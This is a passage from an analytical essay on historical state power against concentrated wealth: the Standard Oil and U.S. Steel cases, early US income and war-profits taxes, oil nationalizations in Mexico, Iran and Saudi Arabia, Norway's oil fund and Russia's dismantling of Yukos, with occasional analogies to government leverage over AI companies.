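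Competition had also weakened Standard before the court broke it up. New oil fields in Texas and competitors such as Gulf, Texaco and Shell had reduced its share of refining to less than 70% by 1911. The Cato Institute essay argues that the case was wrongly decided, but it describes one benefit of the break-up. A chemist at Standard's Indiana company had developed thermal cracking, which more than doubled the gasoline a refinery could get from a barrel of crude. Headquarters thought it foolhardy to use the process at scale, and the Indiana company did so only once it was independent.

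Congress had already acted more directly against companies' political influence. Standard had given $250,000 to the fund Hanna raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. In 1907 the Tillman Act banned companies from contributing to campaigns for national office, though their owners could still give their own money. Nineteen states had similar laws by the end of 1908.

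### The government's dependence on J. P. Morgan

During these years the government twice needed help from J. P. Morgan, the country's most powerful banker. In early 1895 people were exchanging paper money for gold so quickly that the Treasury was close to running out, and Congress refused to authorize a bond payable in gold. President Cleveland turned to Morgan, who worked with August Belmont, the Rothschilds' representative in New York. Their syndicate supplied about $65 million in gold, at least half from Europe, and used its influence to limit further withdrawals. In return it received government bonds at 104.5, which it resold to investors at 112.25.

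The difference provoked accusations that Morgan had profited from the government's distress. By the following January the Treasury needed gold again, and this time it offered $100 million of bonds to the public and received bids for several times that amount. The government therefore depended on Morgan less than it had seemed to, at least when it had time to organize an alternative.

The federal government had little time to act in the panic of October 1907, when depositors rushed to withdraw money from New York's trust companies. The United States had no central bank. The Treasury placed about $25 million in New York banks, and J. P. Morgan and his fellow bankers largely decided which institutions to rescue. Early in November, a large brokerage that had borrowed against shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company was in danger of failing. U.S. Steel, which Morgan had put together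 in 1901, offered to buy Tennessee Coal, a competitor. Two of U.S. Steel's leaders went to the White House to ask whether the government would object, and President Roosevelt said he would not stand in the way.

This was an acute case of structural dependence on capital. The president who had sued Morgan's railroad company five years earlier let Morgan's steel company take over a rival because he feared what would happen if he refused. The dependence did not last, partly because Congress concluded from the panic that the country needed a public lender and created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

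In 1911 Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, sued to break up U.S. Steel and cited the Tennessee purchase against it. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1920 by 4–3, with two justices not taking part. It held that neither size alone nor unused power was an offence. U.S. Steel had met with its competitors to keep prices up, but the meetings had ended before the suit, and the majority took them as evidence that the company could not control prices alone. The majority also feared that breaking up the company would harm the public interest, including foreign trade. The rule of reason, which had counted against Standard Oil because of its conduct towards rivals, therefore protected U.S. Steel, which had treated its rivals more gently.

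### Taxing the owners

Congress introduced an income tax in 1894, at 2% on personal incomes above $4,000 and on company profits. The Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895). The Constitution required Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the court held that a tax on income from property, such as rents and dividends, was direct. This made such a tax almost unworkable, because if two states had equal populations but one had half the income, the poorer state's residents would have had to pay twice the rate.

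Pressure for an income tax returned in 1909. Taft and conservative Republicans headed off an immediate vote by offering a 1% tax on company profits above $5,000 and a constitutional amendment allowing an income tax, which some of them expected the states to reject. The Supreme Court upheld the company tax in 1911 as a charge on the privilege of doing business as a corporation. The tax raised only about $21 million in its first year. Taft had recommended it partly because officials would have to examine company accounts, and this gave the government some of the knowledge it needed to regulate companies.

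The states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment in February 1913. It let Congress tax income from any source without dividing the tax among the states by population. Congress adopted an income tax that year with a top rate of 7% on income above $500,000. By 1918 the top rate was 77%.

Congress also taxed wartime profits. From 1917, a company could keep a normal return on its capital, usually 7% to 9%, before paying an excess-profits tax on the rest at graduated rates of 20% to 60%. The law for 1918 was harsher. Suppose a company had capital of $100 million and earned $10 million a year before the war but $30 million in 1918. Leaving aside a small fixed allowance, its first $8 million was exempt, and it owed 30% of the next $12 million and 65% of the last $10 million, or $10.1 million in all. However, it had to pay 80% of its gain over pre-war profits instead if that was more. Its gain was $20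 million, so it paid $16 million.

The tax on 1918 profits yielded about $2.5 billion, more than three times all federal revenue in fiscal year 1916. It was hard to administer because many merged companies had issued shares worth far more than their assets had cost, and officials had to decide how much capital each company really had. A similar tax on AI companies would raise the same problem.

Citizen leverage helps explain why such rates became possible. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that democracies taxed the rich heavily when they conscripted large armies, because it seemed unfair to demand men's lives while owners profited from the war. The American timing fits this argument. Congress introduced conscription in May 1917 and passed the steep excess-profits rates that October, and the government took control of the railways in December. Once the army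 had gone home, Congress abolished the excess-profits tax from the start of 1922 and kept the income tax, but cut its top rate to 25% by 1925.

### How long the response took

If industrial concentration dates from about 1880, when Standard Oil controlled 90% of American oil refining, the state's coercive and taxing powers both took more than thirty years to have much effect on the trusts' owners.

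| Use of state power | Concentration | Statute | Effect | Years from concentration to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of Standard Oil | about 1880 | 1890 | 1911 | 31 |
| Break-up of Northern Securities | 1901 | 1890 | 1904 | 3 |
| Heavy taxes on large incomes and profits | about 1880 | 1894 (struck down), 1909, 1913 | 1917 | 37 |

Congress took about ten years to pass a law that could be used against Standard Oil, presidents took another sixteen to bring the decisive suit, and the courts took less than five to decide it. Presidents took that long partly because of the ruling in the sugar case and partly because officials like Olney did not want to use the Act. Northern Securities went much faster, with a law already in force and a president who wanted to enforce it. Taxation took longer because five justices had blocked it, and reversing their ruling required a constitutional amendment.

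### Whether regulation tamed the companies

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that big business had shaped the reforms of these years for its own benefit. In his account, the great mergers failed to end competition, so corporate leaders asked Washington to stabilize their markets. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a congressional committee in 1911 that he favoured federal supervision, even of prices. The big meatpackers accepted federal inspection in 1906, which reassured foreign buyers and burdened smaller competitors.

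Some of the figures Lamoreaux collects fit this account. About two thirds of the 100 largest firms of 1903 went into liquidation or lost ground within two decades. Of the 100 largest in 1919, more than 90% at least kept the real value of their assets for half a century. Large companies were thus much more secure after the reforms than before. But Lamoreaux attributes this mainly to what the firms learned to do in response. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited mergers that would substantially reduce competition, so firms invested in research, advertising and their own supply chains instead of buying up rivals.

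Kolko's critics point out that regulation often hurt the firms he said it served. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) describes federal regulators refusing the railroads the higher rates they needed to attract investment. Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform* (1999) traces much of the legislation to representatives of farmers in the South and West. In 1903, Standard Oil lobbied against creating the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency for investigating large companies. Roosevelt released a telegram that exposed the lobbying, which helped him win the vote in Congress.

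Other businesses were among the strongest supporters of action against the trusts. *Tarring the Trust* (Reksulak and Shughart 2012) traces the case against Standard Oil to an alliance of its rivals. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose articles turned the public against the company, got information from her brother, the treasurer of a competing oil firm. The rivals' involvement does not make her charges false, but it shows that a state may act against one set of owners at the request of another.

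The meatpackers' experience does not fit easily into any account in which one side controlled the outcome, because the state changed the packers' behaviour without winning in court. Four firms came to dominate the fresh beef trade by developing refrigerated transport, then colluded to keep prices up. Roosevelt wanted to distinguish "good" trusts from "bad" ones, a difference that EconoFact's *Are Past Antitrust Approaches Appropriate Today* (2024) connects with how ruthlessly they treated competitors. His Bureau of Corporations investigated the packers and largely cleared them in 1905, to public outrage. A court then ruled that prosecutors could not use the data the Bureau had collected, so their case failed. In 1912 a jury that had struggled to follow the figures acquitted the packers of criminal charges. Yet the day after the verdict, the owners of the packers' joint company announced its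 dissolution, because they had learned that collusion invited prosecution.

These failures helped persuade Congress to create the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, with power to act against "unfair methods of competition". Both parties supported it by large majorities, which suggests a broader demand than Kolko allowed for. The commission's later history supports him better, since Lamoreaux writes that business interests had essentially captured it by the late 1920s. But by 1935, three years after voters replaced the administration, it was filing many more complaints and winning most of its court cases.

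## Oil nationalizations, 1938–1980

Several of the companies created by the break-up of Standard Oil later produced oil abroad, where their shareholders lost far more than they had in 1911. Between 1938 and 1980, the governments of Mexico, Saudi Arabia and most other large oil exporters took over fields and refineries that these companies and their European rivals had built. None of these governments came close to the United States in force or administrative capacity. For the counterweight claim, these cases are the best historical evidence that a state can defeat very rich owners, but they are much weaker evidence that its citizens benefit.

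### Why an investor's position weakens

The American economist Raymond Vernon gave the usual explanation, the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company that is choosing where to drill can play countries off against each other, so governments that want the investment have to offer good terms. Once the company has paid for wells and pipelines, it cannot take them away, and the government can demand more. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe two other changes that strengthen the government's position. The project may prove more profitable than expected, which makes the original terms look too generous. Local firms and workers also learn the business, so the government needs the company less.

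A hypothetical oil well costs $100 million to drill. It then produces $50 million of oil a year for five years and costs $10 million a year to run, which leaves a surplus of $40 million a year, or $200 million in all. The company could make a $20 million profit by drilling in another country, so, ignoring interest, it needs to keep at least $120 million of the surplus. The government can therefore tax the surplus at up to 40%, which raises $80 million. At 45%, the company would keep only $110 million and would drill elsewhere.

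After the company has drilled the well, it cannot get the $100 million back by leaving. If the government then raises the tax to 95%, the company keeps $2 million a year by pumping and nothing by leaving, so it pumps. Drilling the well has therefore raised the government's best rate from 40% to nearly 100%.

So far, the example has assumed that the government loses nothing by breaking its word. But a company that pays 95% has little reason to repair the well or report its output honestly, and a company that loses the well will take its engineers home. Suppose that the surplus falls by 40% in either case. Suppose also that a company that trusted the government would have drilled a second well, worth another $80 million in tax, but that now nobody will. Finally, the company may retaliate by getting buyers to boycott the oil for two of the five years. The table shows the government's total income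 at the normal price and if the price doubles during the first well's lifetime only.

| Government's choice | Normal price | Doubled price |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tax at 40% | $160 million | $260 million |
| Take the whole surplus | $120 million | $270 million |
| Take the whole surplus and face a boycott | $72 million | $162 million |

At the normal price, the government does better by keeping its promise. When the price doubles, the existing well becomes more valuable relative to the one the government might get later, and the government gains by seizing it unless a boycott follows. A ruler who did not expect to be in office for the second well would be in the same position as Olson's short-lived autocrat. He would compare $120 million with $80 million and seize the first well even at the normal price.

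Companies can deliberately raise the cost of seizure. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad. According to a study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues cite, it got nearly full compensation, while its competitor Anaconda, which had no such alliances in Chile, got nothing. Oil companies in Canada could not move the oil fields, but they defeated a national energy programme in the 1980s by enlisting the American government, cancelling investments and moving their drilling rigs out of the country.

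The expectation of a seizure can also reduce output. Many foreign concessions in Venezuela were due to expire in 1983, and the companies cut back on exploration long before then. Output fell from 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 2.3 million in 1975, partly because of these cutbacks and partly because the government wanted to conserve oil. The industry became state property in January 1976.

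### Mexico

Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938. Decker and Bucheli's history of such seizures divides them into three waves, and Mexico's came at the end of the first, in which revolutionary governments of the 1920s and 1930s expelled foreign firms. Mexico's 1917 constitution had declared that underground oil belonged to the nation, but foreign companies still controlled it twenty years later.

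The final dispute was about wages. Mexican oil workers went on strike in 1937, and a labour board awarded them increases worth 26 million pesos a year. The companies said they couldn't afford this and refused to comply even after the Supreme Court upheld the award. On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the companies. The largest was Mexican Eagle, which Shell controlled. Standard Oil of New Jersey also lost its Mexican business.

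The companies organized a boycott and tried to keep tankers and spare parts from Pemex, the new state oil company. Mexico sold oil to Germany, Italy and Japan instead. Its output fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to 39 million in 1938 and took most of a decade to recover. The United States put some economic pressure on Mexico but did not use force, because President Franklin Roosevelt wanted Mexican cooperation as war approached.

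In 1942 two valuers, one from the Mexican government and one from the U.S. government, set compensation for most of the American companies at about $24 million. The companies had claimed many times that amount, mainly because they counted the oil still in the ground as theirs, while Mexico insisted it owed them only for what they had built. Mexican Eagle's owners settled in 1947 for about $81 million plus interest.

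Many Mexicans supported the expropriation, and some queued to donate jewellery and livestock towards the compensation. Pemex sold Mexicans cheap fuel. The oil workers did less well, because the government was short of money and put off much of the award that had started the dispute.

### Iran

The British government held just over half of the shares in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, whose refinery at Abadan, Iran, was the largest in the world. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of oil and AI, draws on the work of the historian Katayoun Shafiee to explain how the company answered disputes over its payments to Iran with increasingly technical royalty formulas. Arguing about a formula left little room for other demands, such as those of oil workers or of Iranians who wanted democratic control of the industry. By 1950 the company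 was paying about three times as much in tax to Britain as it paid to Iran.

In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the next month. The law let the government set aside up to a quarter of oil revenue for compensation. Britain responded by sending warships to the Gulf. The company withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. The other large oil companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers, stayed away and pumped more in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to less than 30,000 in 1952.

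Mexico had survived its boycott partly because it could use much of its oil at home. Iran depended on exports, so a boycott left it unable to sell the oil it had nationalized. Mossadegh still held out for two years, until the CIA and British intelligence helped Iranian officers overthrow him in August 1953.

Under a 1954 agreement, Iran formally still owned its oil, but a group of foreign companies ran the industry and split the profits equally with the government. Anglo-Iranian had a 40% share of the group, and five American companies initially had another 40% between them. Iran paid Anglo-Iranian £25 million in compensation, and the new partners paid the company far more for their shares. Output was back above its 1950 level by 1957. The state force that decided the contest came mostly from the owners' home governments.

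### Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco

Saudi Arabia took over a much larger industry without a boycott. The Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, belonged to Texaco and three successors of Standard Oil. Yew and colleagues describe how Aramco, mindful of Standard's antitrust troubles, hired historians and political scientists to present it as a partner in building the Saudi nation. These scholars' work also supported the monarchy's claims to disputed territory. The company and the king each had reason to keep the other strong, so the arrangement was partly a state-firm fusion.

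In 1950 the Saudi king demanded half of Aramco's profits. The company agreed, and the US Treasury let it subtract the new Saudi tax from its American tax bill. That bill fell from about $50 million in 1950 to $6 million in 1951, so much of the Saudi gain came from American public revenue rather than from Aramco's owners.

Saudi Arabia agreed in 1972 to buy a quarter of Aramco's operations and to raise its share to 51% by the early 1980s. After oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, the government no longer wanted to wait. It took a 60% share in 1974, agreed on the outline of a full takeover in 1976 and finished paying in 1980. The price was based on book value, roughly the cost of the equipment minus depreciation. As in Mexico, the owners received nothing for oil in the ground.

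However, the owners kept a profitable role. Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991) describes the terms they reached in 1976, under which the American companies would keep providing technical services for 21 cents a barrel and would market 80% of Saudi output. Saudi Arabia therefore kept the expertise and customers whose loss had ruined Mossadegh's plan. Output rose from about 7.6 million barrels a day in 1973 to about 10 million in 1980.

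### When governments seized companies

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard data on expropriation in developing countries. He counted "acts", each covering all the firms that a country forced out of one industry in one year, so Anaconda's copper mines in Chile count the same as 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy 1992) applies this method to 79 countries from 1960 to 1985. It attributes 374 of the 598 acts to only 28 of the countries' more than 300 governments. Most of these 28 had come to power through a coup or revolution, and nearly all were in countries where foreigners dominated important industries or a former colonial power still had great influence.

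A longer series has 703 acts from 1922 to 2006, more than half of them between 1970 and 1976. Oil accounts for 18% and manufacturing for 24%. These percentages don't show whether factories were at greater risk than oil fields, because they don't account for how many foreign companies each industry had.

By the late 1970s seizures were becoming rare. Kobrin suggested four reasons:

- Governments had already taken most of the oil and mining companies.
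- Memories of colonial rule were fading.
- Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms.
- Countries with large debts needed foreign capital.

Minor (1994) extended the data to 1992 and expected expropriation to stay rare. Kennedy thought it might return if indebted countries came to resent foreign control of their main industries. Expropriation returned in the 2000s, notably in Venezuela and Bolivia, but the oil price was rising sharply by then, which seems to explain it better than debt does.

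Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, tested the effect of oil prices on nationalization. An earlier version of their study, which they summarize in VoxEU's *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, covers 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. They compared years within the same country to control for permanent differences between countries, such as colonial history. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when the head of government faced fewer constraints.

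A tax that rose with the oil price would capture most of the windfall and keep the efficient private producer in place. Guriev and colleagues argue that governments nationalize instead because no one could hold them to such a contract. Olson made a similar argument about an autocrat's promises. When the price is high enough, the immediate gain from seizure outweighs the value of a good reputation.

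These findings fit the worked example well, but most of the cases come from the 1970s, when many things changed at once. Oil prices were high, many former colonies had recently become independent, and governments were copying each other's seizures. The seizures may also have partly caused the high prices, since governments that took control of their oil could then push up its price.

Paasha Mahdavi's *Power Grab* (2020) puts more weight on leaders' own interests, arguing from cross-country statistics and case studies that leaders nationalize to stay in office. The revenue arrives quickly and can buy political support, while the damage to investment and efficiency comes later, possibly under a successor. On this account, a leader may nationalize even if it leaves the country worse off.

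The damage to a country's reputation may also be smaller than the example assumes. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) points out that Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela had all nationalized oil or mining companies before, sometimes more than once, and foreign companies still came back. Reciprocal seizures were not much of a threat either, because developing countries had few companies abroad to seize. *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries* (Andersson, 1989) reports that in the 1980s they hosted about 25% of the world's direct investment but were the source of only about 3% of it.

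Capacity seems to have mattered more. *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968-1976*, a study of 50 countries, found that seizures of resource companies were more common in the more modernized countries. Algeria's oil industry had nine Algerian managers and engineers in 1962. The industry had 970 by 1971, when the government took majority control of the French oil companies there.

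### Whether citizens gained

Oil money paid for schools, hospitals and subsidized fuel in many countries. Saudi citizens received these and paid no income tax, but they could not elect a legislature. Governments that quarreled with foreign oil companies did not necessarily side with the companies' workers. The Saudi king banned strikes in 1956 after stoppages at Aramco. Yew and colleagues note that political elites and foreign oil companies in Iran both treated independent unions as a communist threat.

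In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy popularized the idea of a rentier state, which lives on payments from abroad for its natural resources rather than on taxes from its own people. The ruler of such a state has less need to bargain with citizens, as in Levi's model. Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and several other factors. He proposed that oil lets governments keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, pays for stronger security forces, and produces growth without the education and specialized jobs that help people organize.

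In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross added that oil's harm to democracy only became clear from about 1980. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. The nationalizations transferred it to rulers, who could spend it on staying in power. If he is right, the state's victory over the owners made oil so harmful to democracy. Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" apply similar reasoning to AI.

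Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, since many were poor and autocratic before anyone found it. They therefore tested whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income grew over long periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, rather than comparing different countries with each other. They found no such effect in general, and in some tests found the opposite.

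Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that averaging over a long period could hide a change in the 1970s. When they reanalysed the same data, oil appeared to hinder democracy after the nationalizations but not before. Their point is reasonable, but the later period is much shorter, and many countries without oil were becoming democratic during it. The evidence that oil income helps existing autocrats survive is stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, and Norway is the clearest case of an oil-producing democracy that stayed democratic.

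### Norway's taxes and oil fund

Companies found a large oil field off Norway in 1969. The government set up a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972 and gave it large stakes in new fields, but let private companies stay. In 1975, after oil prices rose, parliament added a special tax of 25% to the ordinary company tax of about 51%. The special tax applied to fields that companies had already developed, so Norway too changed the terms after companies had invested, though through legislation rather than seizure. The combined rate is now 78%.

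Companies still invest at that tax rate because the state shares their costs as well as their profits. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a project that brings in $150 million. If it can deduct the whole cost at 78%, its tax bill falls by $78 million and its own stake is $22 million. It then pays 78% of the income in tax and keeps $33 million. Its return is 50%, the same as it would have been without the tax. Norway's actual rules are close to this, though companies have to spread some of the deductions over several years.

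Norway's government puts its net oil income into a fund that the central bank manages. Parliament decides how much to withdraw each year. Under current guidelines, withdrawals should average about 3% of the fund's value, which is its expected annual return after inflation. The fund was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025. It does not pay each resident a dividend, unlike Alaska's oil fund, which some people propose as a model for AI.

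Norwegians also continued to pay substantial taxes on their wages and purchases, so the government still needed their money and their consent. But Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and a professional civil service long before it had oil. Norway's experience shows that citizens who already control a government can keep control of a huge new source of revenue, but not that setting up a fund would give that control to citizens who lack it.

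### How far the comparison with AI holds

A data centre, like an oil well, is a captive asset once its owner has paid for it. But an oil field can produce for decades, while large technology companies typically write off AI servers over about five or six years. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, and suppliers could refuse to sell them. In the worked example, the seized surplus would shrink every year.

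The record outside oil and mining also suggests caution. Eden and colleagues report that manufacturers, particularly high-technology ones, mostly kept their bargaining power after investing, because governments wanted the next product as well as the existing factory. A study of Mexico's car industry found that the government was strongest before foreign carmakers arrived, when they wanted access to its market, and that the companies grew stronger once local suppliers depended on them. A government that wants something from an AI company might likewise do best to ask for it before government offices and local businesses rely on the company's models.

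Models also differ from oil in that two parties can each have a complete copy. An owner could flee with one copy while the government continued to run another. The government's copy would lose much of its value as competitors released better models, unless the government also kept people who could train a successor. Saudi Arabia solved a similar problem by paying Aramco's former owners 21 cents a barrel to stay, but AI engineers with offers from other countries could demand much more.

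Retaliation may also be easier for AI owners than it was for oil companies. Stopping Iran's exports took lawsuits, warships and the cooperation of the main oil companies. A cloud company can cut off a customer remotely, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its services. This threat would be much weaker against a government that held the model and the computers.

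Yew and colleagues note a limit to their analogy. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies present their product as something any country can develop. They sell governments "sovereign AI", systems that a country supposedly controls itself, but the buyer may remain as dependent as the oil states were. British oil companies ran training schools that mainly taught people to be more productive workers, not to run the industry. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has trained more than 100,000 developers in India as part of a sovereign AI initiative. Yew and colleagues suggest checking whether such training teaches general skills or only the use of one supplier's tools.

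The oil companies were also foreign, and resentment of foreign control was central to the seizures Kennedy studied. Similar resentment could arise in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is developing data centres, but it would not give the American government a reason to act against American owners. Vernon came to think that similar conflicts would spread to companies' home countries. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) describes how, in his last book, he expected multinationals to face growing hostility there from unions and local governments. A home government can reach AI owners more easily than Mexico could reach Shell, because the headquarters, the leading engineers and most of the computers are in its territory. No foreign navy is likely to come to the owners' aid. But these owners can vote, finance campaigns and hire former officials, which gives them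 ways to weaken the government's will to act that Anglo-Iranian never had in Britain's dispute with Mossadegh.

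## Russia and the oil company Yukos, 1995–2007

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer until the Russian government dismantled it. Police arrested its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in October 2003. Fourteen months later a state company took over its most important oilfields, and by November 2007 Yukos no longer existed. Khodorkovsky had belonged to a group of bankers with great influence over the previous president, but he and his partners still lost almost all of their company in four years. By comparison, the American government took about thirty years to break up Standard Oil, whose shareholders kept their shares.

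### The loans-for-shares auctions

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government badly needed money, but parliament had forbidden it to privatize stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round the ban, known as loans for shares. Russian investors would lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government did not repay the loans by September 1996, the investors could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. Treisman (2010) reports in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* that the investors lent about $800 million against stakes in twelve companies. The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

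The government let some banks organize auctions they were also bidding in. Khodorkovsky's Bank Menatep ran the Yukos auction in December 1995 and won 45% of the company for a loan of $159 million. A second auction on the same day brought the total to 78% for $309.1 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*. Three rival banks complained of rigging. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Potanin's bank won an auction it had organized for a stake in the mining company Norilsk Nickel, although a rival had bid nearly twice as much.

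Treisman compared what the state finally received for five of the stakes with their stock market value in October 1995.

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | Khodorkovsky | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Potanin | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
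| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | its own managers | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | its own managers | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

Treisman thinks most of these prices were less scandalous than their reputation suggests. Governments elsewhere typically sold shares in state companies about 34% below the market price. Russian buyers also took on large debts and the risk that a Communist president would cancel the sales. This is a reasonable defence of the Yukos price, but it does not justify letting a bidder run the auction.

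The lenders could not sell the shares until after the presidential election of mid-1996, which gave them a stake in its outcome. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win. The leading bankers, whom Russians called oligarchs, helped to finance Yeltsin's campaign, and television stations under their influence supported him. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Treisman is less sure, because the bankers had good reason to fear the Communists anyway. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions, yet he used his NTV network to support Yeltsin.

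The best evidence of capture dates from after the election. Some of the shares had risen considerably, so the government could have repaid the loans and resold the shares for more. Instead, it let the deadline pass and appointed Potanin deputy prime minister. Treisman found no concrete allegation of a bribe and guesses that ministers were too busy keeping the sick president alive to fight the bankers.

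The capture was also less complete than the bankers claimed. Berezovsky said in 1996 that he and six others controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that the revenues of their main industrial companies came to about 6% of national income, and he doubts that a fuller count would exceed 15%.

### The understanding with Putin

Khodorkovsky's group forced out minority shareholders, sometimes by breaking the law, and then improved the company. Yukos's reported pre-tax profits rose 36-fold between 1996 and 2001. Its shares were worth $646 million in 1996 and $32.8 billion by the end of 2003.

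Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and moved first against the owners of television networks. Police jailed Gusinsky for several days that June, and he later lost NTV to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. Berezovsky left the country before the end of the year. In July Putin met about twenty leading businessmen in the Kremlin. They signed no agreement, but most accounts describe an understanding that Putin would not reopen the privatizations if the businessmen paid their taxes and kept out of politics. No court could enforce this understanding, as with the promises of Olson's autocrat.

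Khodorkovsky increasingly ignored these terms. He financed two liberal opposition parties, while other Yukos shareholders supported Communist candidates. The company also lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he questioned the price that Rosneft, a state oil company, had paid for a smaller producer, and suggested the deal was corrupt. Putin asked in reply how Yukos had acquired its own reserves. Yukos also wanted to build private pipelines, which would have weakened the state's control of oil exports, and its owners discussed selling a large stake to ExxonMobil or Chevron.

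It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Funding the opposition threatened Putin politically, but the talks with American companies may explain the timing, because seizing Yukos would have been much riskier once an American oil company owned part of it.

### From arrest to bankruptcy

Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003. On 25 October armed officers boarded Khodorkovsky's plane at an airport in Siberia and arrested him. Prosecutors froze a large block of Yukos shares a few days later, and he resigned as head of the company. In 2005 a Moscow court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion. He spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him.

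After the arrest removed Yukos's leader, tax claims destroyed the company. The European Court of Human Rights, in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), describes how the claims developed. A local tax office inspected Yukos in early 2003 and found only minor errors. That December the national tax ministry inspected it again and within three weeks reported a huge unpaid bill for 2000. Bills for three more tax years followed during 2004.

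| Tax year | Date of bill | Back taxes | Interest | Penalties | Total (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14 April 2004 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.2 | 99.4 |
| 2001 | 2 September 2004 | 50.8 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 119.9 |
| 2002 | 16 November 2004 | 90.3 | 31.5 | 72.0 | 193.8 |
| 2003 | 6 December 2004 | 86.2 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 170.4 |
| All four | | 275.3 | 107.4 | 200.8 | 583.5 |

The total was about $20 billion before courts reduced it slightly. It was nearly twice Yukos's yearly sales, which news agencies had put at 296 billion roubles in 2002. More than half of it was interest and penalties.

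Yukos received the first bill on 15 April 2004 and had until the next day to pay. The government said such deadlines were normal and cited a refinery that had one day to pay 53 million roubles. Yukos's bill was almost 1,900 times as large. On 15 April a Moscow court also barred the company from selling some of its assets. Yukos protested that it could not raise the money without selling them. It offered shares in Sibneft instead, but officials refused because Sibneft's former owners were suing to get most of the shares back.

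In July bailiffs seized Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced more than half of Yukos's oil. A Moscow judge ruled the seizure unlawful in August, but an appeal court reversed the ruling twelve days later. Yukos's debt grew from 106 billion roubles when officials decided to sell the subsidiary to 431 billion by the time of the auction.

Bailiffs put 76.79% of Yuganskneftegaz up for sale on 19 December 2004. Gazprom's oil subsidiary had planned to bid with loans from Western banks. Three days before the sale, a bankruptcy court in Texas, where Yukos had sought protection, temporarily barred the subsidiary and the banks from taking part. The subsidiary attended but made no offer. The only bidder was Baikalfinansgrup, a new and almost unknown company, which opened at $8.65 billion and then raised its own bid to $9.4 billion. Putin said its owners were private individuals with long experience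 in energy. Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup within days of the sale.

The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the discount at more than 60%, but the valuation by the government's adviser, a branch of Dresdner Bank, implies 22% to 33%. The adviser valued the whole subsidiary at $15.7–18.3 billion, leaving out tax claims against the subsidiary itself, which the government later put at 102 billion roubles, or about $3.7 billion. If the buyer really had to pay those claims, $9.4 billion was near the bottom of the fair range. Tax claims therefore forced the sale and also lowered the price. Yukos complained that officials later let Rosneft defer the subsidiary's tax debts, although they had refused Yukos the same treatment.

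Foreign banks that had lent Yukos $1 billion in September 2003 demanded repayment after the tax case began. In December 2005 they agreed to sell their remaining claim to Rosneft. In March 2006 they petitioned for Yukos's bankruptcy, and Rosneft replaced them as creditor three weeks later. The creditors rejected a rescue plan, and the court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006. A court-appointed trustee sold the remaining assets at 17 auctions in 2007 for about $33.3 billion.

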